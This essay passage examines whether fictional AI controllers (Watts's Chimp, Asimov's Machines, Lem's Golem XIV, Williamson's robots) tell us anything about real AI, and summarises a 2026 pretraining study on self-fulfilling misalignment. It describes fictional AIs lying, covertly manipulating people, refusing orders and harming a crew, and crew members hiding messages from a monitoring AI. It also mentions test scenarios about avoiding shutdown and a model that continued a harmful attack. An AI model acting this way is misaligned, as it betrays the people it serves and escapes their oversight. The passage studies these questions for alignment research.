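Using the mother or the gorillas to predict what AI will do can also become a way of restating what someone already expects. People think of the mother if they expect AI to care about them, and of the gorillas if they expect it to be indifferent. Neither case gives any information about which motives an AI system will have.

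The brain is the only one of these analogies in which a controller benefits from being limited, and the benefit comes from rules that barely change rather than from low intelligence itself. Engineers could also give fixed rules to a very capable system, but it would be more likely to find ways around them.

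## Science fiction as evidence

Peter Watts's Sunflower stories imagine in detail a controller that has to follow the same orders for millions of years. The stories, which include "The Island" (2009) and the short novel *The Freeze-Frame Revolution* (2018), take place aboard the *Eriophora*, an asteroid converted into a starship. Letson explains in *Russell Letson reviews The Freeze-Frame Revolution by Peter Watts* that the ship builds gates so that later travellers can cross the galaxy faster than light. A computer called the Chimp runs the ship and wakes a handful of the roughly 30,000 people sleeping on board when the work runs into trouble.

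### Why the builders made the Chimp dim

The builders limited the Chimp's intelligence on purpose. A review by Boing Boing (2018) gives the reason: a computer able to solve every possible problem would probably go mad, or decide after a few million years that it no longer had to follow orders. The argument has five premises:

1. The mission needs a controller that will still follow its orders after millions of years.
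2. A controller clever enough to handle every problem alone would probably abandon its orders in that time.
3. A dimmer controller would keep to them.
4. People can solve the problems that the dimmer controller can't.
5. Those people will go on wanting the mission to succeed.

The last two premises are drawbacks of the design. Because the builders left some judgement out of the Chimp, they must get it from the crew.

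The opening of "The Island", which StoryBundle reprints, has an example of this. The star ahead is flickering in a pattern that looks like a signal, so the Chimp wakes the narrator. She suggests turning some of the construction robots into a makeshift telescope. Her son worries that this would take resources from the build, and the Chimp agrees with him. She tells it to consider the risk from something that can dim a whole star. It answers that it can't because it doesn't have enough information. It reassigns the robots only when she points out that they could get that information.

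The Chimp's mistake is easy to correct when somebody is awake, but that is rare. Suppose each of the 30,000 people can spend 30 years awake before growing old. Spread over the 66 million years that the ship has been travelling, their combined 900,000 waking years would keep one person on duty for about five days a year, or a crew of five for one day. The rest of the time, the Chimp makes every decision alone, including whether to wake someone. It recognised that a flickering star was beyond it, but it might mistake another danger for routine and wake nobody.

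### How the plan goes wrong

In one respect the plan succeeds completely. After 66 million years the Chimp is still building gates as instructed.

The crew are less constant. Amazing Stories notes in its review that the crew have never seen evidence that other humans are following them or still exist. Some lose their sense of purpose and plan a mutiny, although the builders had bred, educated and conditioned them for the mission, so the fifth premise fails. The sleeping crew resemble the archived advisers in the lock-in argument, but they keep their memories between wakings and so have time to become disillusioned.

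A defender of the Chimp could correctly point out that the crew are more intelligent than the Chimp and that their motives are the ones that changed. But the change is understandable, because people who spend their lives building gates for travellers who never appear might well start to wonder why. They may also be right to doubt. If nobody is left to use the gates, the Chimp's constancy only wastes the crew's lives, and the Chimp isn't clever enough to consider that possibility.

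The Chimp is also less predictable than it looks. According to Boing Boing, it carries long-term orders that it doesn't know about or understand, including orders to kill the crew in stages as the mission nears its end. The people who wrote those orders could have predicted the killings, but the crew couldn't, however well they knew the Chimp. A simple controller is predictable to someone who knows its instructions, but the people who live with it may not know them. According to File 770, the crew also discover that the Chimp has been lying to them, so its limited intelligence doesn't make it honest.

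The mutineers also exploit the Chimp's blind spots. Letson describes them finding parts of the ship where it can't see or hear them, and hiding messages in games, jokes and music. The Chimp is still a formidable opponent because its builders limited only some of its abilities. It has a perfect memory, great computing power and sensors almost everywhere, and it never sleeps. But it is worse at realising that a piece of music might be a message, which makes it badly suited to overseeing cleverer beings who cooperate against it, even if it builds gates well.

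Watts himself doesn't seem to think that dimmer machines are safer in general. In *First Contact, Consciousness, and Artificial Intelligence*, McLaughlin (2024) asked him whether there was any hope of making a superintelligent AI share human interests. Watts said that a dumb machine with unlimited power might turn the whole planet into paperclips, as in the thought experiment, but that a superintelligent one would understand that its boss hadn't meant it to. In this argument, the danger is low intelligence. The argument has a gap, because a machine could understand what its boss meant and still not care. Watts also said in the interview that a superintelligent machine could achieve almost any goal more easily if it took control of everything.

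### Other fictional controllers

In Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*, greater intelligence changes what machines pursue. The American military builds ever more intelligent computers to plan its wars, but the most advanced ones lose interest in strategy and turn to philosophy. Golem XIV refuses to cooperate even when the military threatens to dismantle it, and gives lectures on human nature instead.

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels describe a comfortable civilisation run by artificial Minds far more intelligent than people. In *Look to Windward* (2000), Banks explains that these Minds carry some of the character of the civilisation that made them. Builders can make a perfect AI without this bias, but it always leaves the material universe at once. Builders who want a Mind to stay and help must therefore accept some imperfection, but the Mind can still be highly intelligent.

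Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is the most favourable to capable controllers. Machines that manage the world economy begin to make small errors. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the errors are deliberate and reduce the influence of people who want to get rid of the Machines. The Machines have concluded that humanity would be worse off without them. Calvin knew all along that they had to protect humanity, but she can explain the errors only after they have happened. Like chess programs, the Machines have a predictable goal but take unpredictable actions.

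Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) is a warning about controllers that never change. Its robots have one directive, to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They take away every dangerous tool and hobby, and operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. Their inventor had protected the directive against tampering, so even he can't change it when he sees what it leads to. The directive was wrong from the start, and the robots still follow it as designed.

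These stories cover most of the possibilities, so anyone can find one to support either side. Intelligent machines abandon their purpose in Lem's stories and keep it in Asimov's, while controllers that hold rigidly to their orders end up threatening the people around them in both Watts's and Williamson's.

### What a story can establish

An argument is valid only if its conclusion holds in every possible case where its premises do, so a single coherent counterexample can refute it, even a fictional one. In *The Freeze-Frame Revolution*, the first four premises are all true of the *Eriophora*, yet its crew are plotting to take over the ship. Those four premises therefore don't guarantee that the mission is safe. The argument also needs the fifth, and a designer who had overlooked it would learn that from the book. "With Folded Hands" is a counterexample to the claim that a controller is safe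 if its goal never changes.

A story can also suggest a mechanism to look for. An engineer who had read Watts might ask whether a controller contains instructions that take effect only late in its operation, or whether the experts it consults could communicate without the controller detecting it. The engineer would then have to test whether the real system worked that way.

No story can show how often such things would happen, as Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). A forecaster can assign 30% to one outcome and 20% to another, and can admit to not knowing, but a novelist has to pick one outcome and fill in the details. Yudkowsky makes fun of the idea of a novel written like a forecast, in which the hero's weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%.

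Details make a story more convincing but less likely to come true. If a plot depends on 20 separate details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. But readers remember a computer called the Chimp, and the name makes the plot feel like a single possibility instead of 20 guesses.

Plots also need conflict. Yudkowsky quotes Nick Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, though this may be much more likely than a heroic victory over robot soldiers. A novel in which the Chimp builds gates for 66 million years with a contented crew would be dull, so the mutiny is not evidence that such crews tend to rebel. Watts also chose how long the Chimp stays obedient, and could have written 66 years or 66 billion, so its obedience does not show that dim controllers tend to be loyal.

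People treat fiction as evidence even when they know it is invented. Yudkowsky complains that they treat *The Terminator* like a historical case from another planet. He admits to having done something similar. Someone cited a character in one of Vernor Vinge's novels as a sign that linking brains to computers wouldn't increase intelligence much. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, before realising that the character didn't exist, so there was nothing to explain.

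He worries more that a familiar story determines which possibilities people consider at all. People who start a debate with *The Matrix* have already assumed a war between humans and machines, and may never ask what other kinds of AI someone could build. Butterick, in *Domination*, likewise thinks that old stories about human mastery of technology have narrowed people's ideas of what AI could become and what damage it could do. Comparing stories with opposite endings helps a little, since nobody can treat both the Chimp and Asimov's Machines as the obvious future, but it doesn't help people consider possibilities that no author has written about.

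A story's setting can also leave out a problem that real builders would face. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, expected human competition to favour unrestrained machines over restrained ones. The *Eriophora* has no rivals, so Watts's builders never face competitive pressure to remove their AI's limit.

### Characters smarter than their authors

In the same essay, Vinge wrote that science fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations soon led to minds they couldn't imagine. AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?* quotes the rule he drew from this, that characters can't be significantly smarter than their authors. This parallels the argument that nobody can predict all the moves of a better chess player.

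In an interview with *Lightspeed*, Vernor Vinge said that if Mark Twain were brought to the present, he would understand the modern world within a day or two if somebody explained it to him, but no explanation would help a goldfish. He thought that people would be in the goldfish's position after superhuman intelligence arrived.

Authors can partly get around the limit by spending a month on a decision that a character makes in a second, or by inventing a puzzle to fit a solution they already have. Both methods make a character seem quicker or more brilliant than the author without producing an idea that the author couldn't have had. According to LessWrong's page on the rule, Vinge suggested other approaches, such as keeping superhuman minds out of sight or writing about them only after some disaster has reduced them to a mortal level. In his own novels he made superhuman intelligence physically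 impossible in parts of the galaxy, and he called this a "magical assumption".

The other stories use similar methods. Golem XIV gives lectures that a human audience can follow, Asimov's Machines never explain themselves, and Banks's perfect AIs leave before he has to describe what they think. A dim computer is just as convenient for an author, whatever Watts's reasons for inventing the Chimp. Readers can follow a plot against it because they can understand what it misses. A mutiny against a superintelligence would probably either fail immediately or succeed through a mistake that no superintelligence would make.

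The limit matters most for the claim that intelligence makes motives unpredictable. An author can say that a machine's purposes are beyond human understanding, but a human invented everything the machine does in the book. If readers can work out what it wanted, its purposes weren't beyond them, and if they can't, the author may have left the reason out. Watts told McLaughlin that an enhanced character whom readers can understand is obviously not that smart, and that an intelligible story therefore undermines its own premise. His novel *Blindsight* (2006) deals with this by using a narrator whose job is to translate the thoughts of cleverer people without really understanding them.

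Vinge's rule, however, is about a character's thoughts and actions, and an author can still know what the character wants. Asimov decided that his Machines wanted to protect humanity, so he knew their motive. An author can therefore give a superhuman machine an entirely predictable motive without being able to work out the best way for it to act on that motive. Writers' difficulty with brilliant characters is no reason to think that real superhuman machines would have strange goals.

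In his essay, Vinge also made an argument about immortal people that applies to the Chimp. He argued that a mind can't live forever unless its capacity grows, because within a few millennia it would turn into a "repeating tape loop". If it did grow, it might end up with little fellow-feeling for what it had once been. Both prospects are frightening for a person, but the *Eriophora*'s builders would have welcomed a tape loop, as long as it contained the right instructions and nothing new ever happened.

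### Stories in training data

Even if stories are poor evidence about AI, they might affect how it turns out. Writers of cautionary tales usually hope to do this by influencing people. Watts told Lightspeed he wrote one story to show what could go wrong if companies linked human brains together. A co-founder of Neuralink, which makes brain implants, liked it enough to recommend it to a reading group. The founder of a major AI company liked it too, and still hopes to build a hive mind. Watts concluded that people may have overestimated science fiction's value as a warning.

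Stories can also influence AI models directly. Developers first train a language model to predict huge amounts of text, including novels about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive AI. A model that learns from this text how an AI usually behaves might then behave that way when told that it is an AI. In 2025 the researcher Alex Turner called this self-fulfilling misalignment.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of the idea. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, using different text for each:

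- ordinary web text
- web text without most of its discussion of AI, including passages about sinister fictional machines such as HAL 9000
- ordinary web text plus documents in which AI systems misbehave
- ordinary web text plus documents in which AI systems face similar situations and behave well

The added documents made up about 1% of the training text. Other AI models wrote them as research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plots.

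The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. One action was aligned, and the other would help an AI with almost any goal of its own, for example by avoiding shutdown. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model's own values. This came from *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

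| Training text | Scenarios the added documents covered | Scenarios they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect. They also worked in scenarios that no document covered, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

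The evidence that stories about bad AI cause bad behaviour is weaker. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action 50% of the time, so a rise from 45% to 51% could mean that the model's choices became more random rather than more misaligned. The documents about misbehaving AI also made no difference in scenarios they didn't cover. Removing discussion of AI lowered the rates in both columns, which suggests that ordinary text about AI does some harm, but this removed news and research as well as fiction.

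Before releasing a model, developers train it further to be helpful and safe, which might erase what it picked up from stories. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training and then told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model that had read about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time in the covered scenarios, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model that had read extra documents about misbehaving AI now did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training.

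Nobody can tell from these results how much of the effect comes from fiction. The added documents mixed stories with papers and news, and Tice and colleagues didn't report separate rates for each kind in their main comparison. They also trained only one model of each type, and all four were far less capable than the best current systems. They cite work by Ji and colleagues (2025) suggesting that early training has more influence on larger models, but they didn't test this themselves. A model's choice between two written options can also differ from how it acts. Mythos 5, for example, wrote that an attack would harm a real person and then continued it.

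If the effect holds for larger models, their motives would be somewhat easier to predict, because knowing what a model was trained on would give a clue to its behaviour before testing. Developers could also use that knowledge to choose better training text. Tice and colleagues point out that their documents about well-behaved AI often describe a system that considers a misaligned action and decides against it. This may be why adding them worked better than removing all mention of the subject. The Chimp would be an awkward example to include because it faithfully follows orders that include killing the crew.
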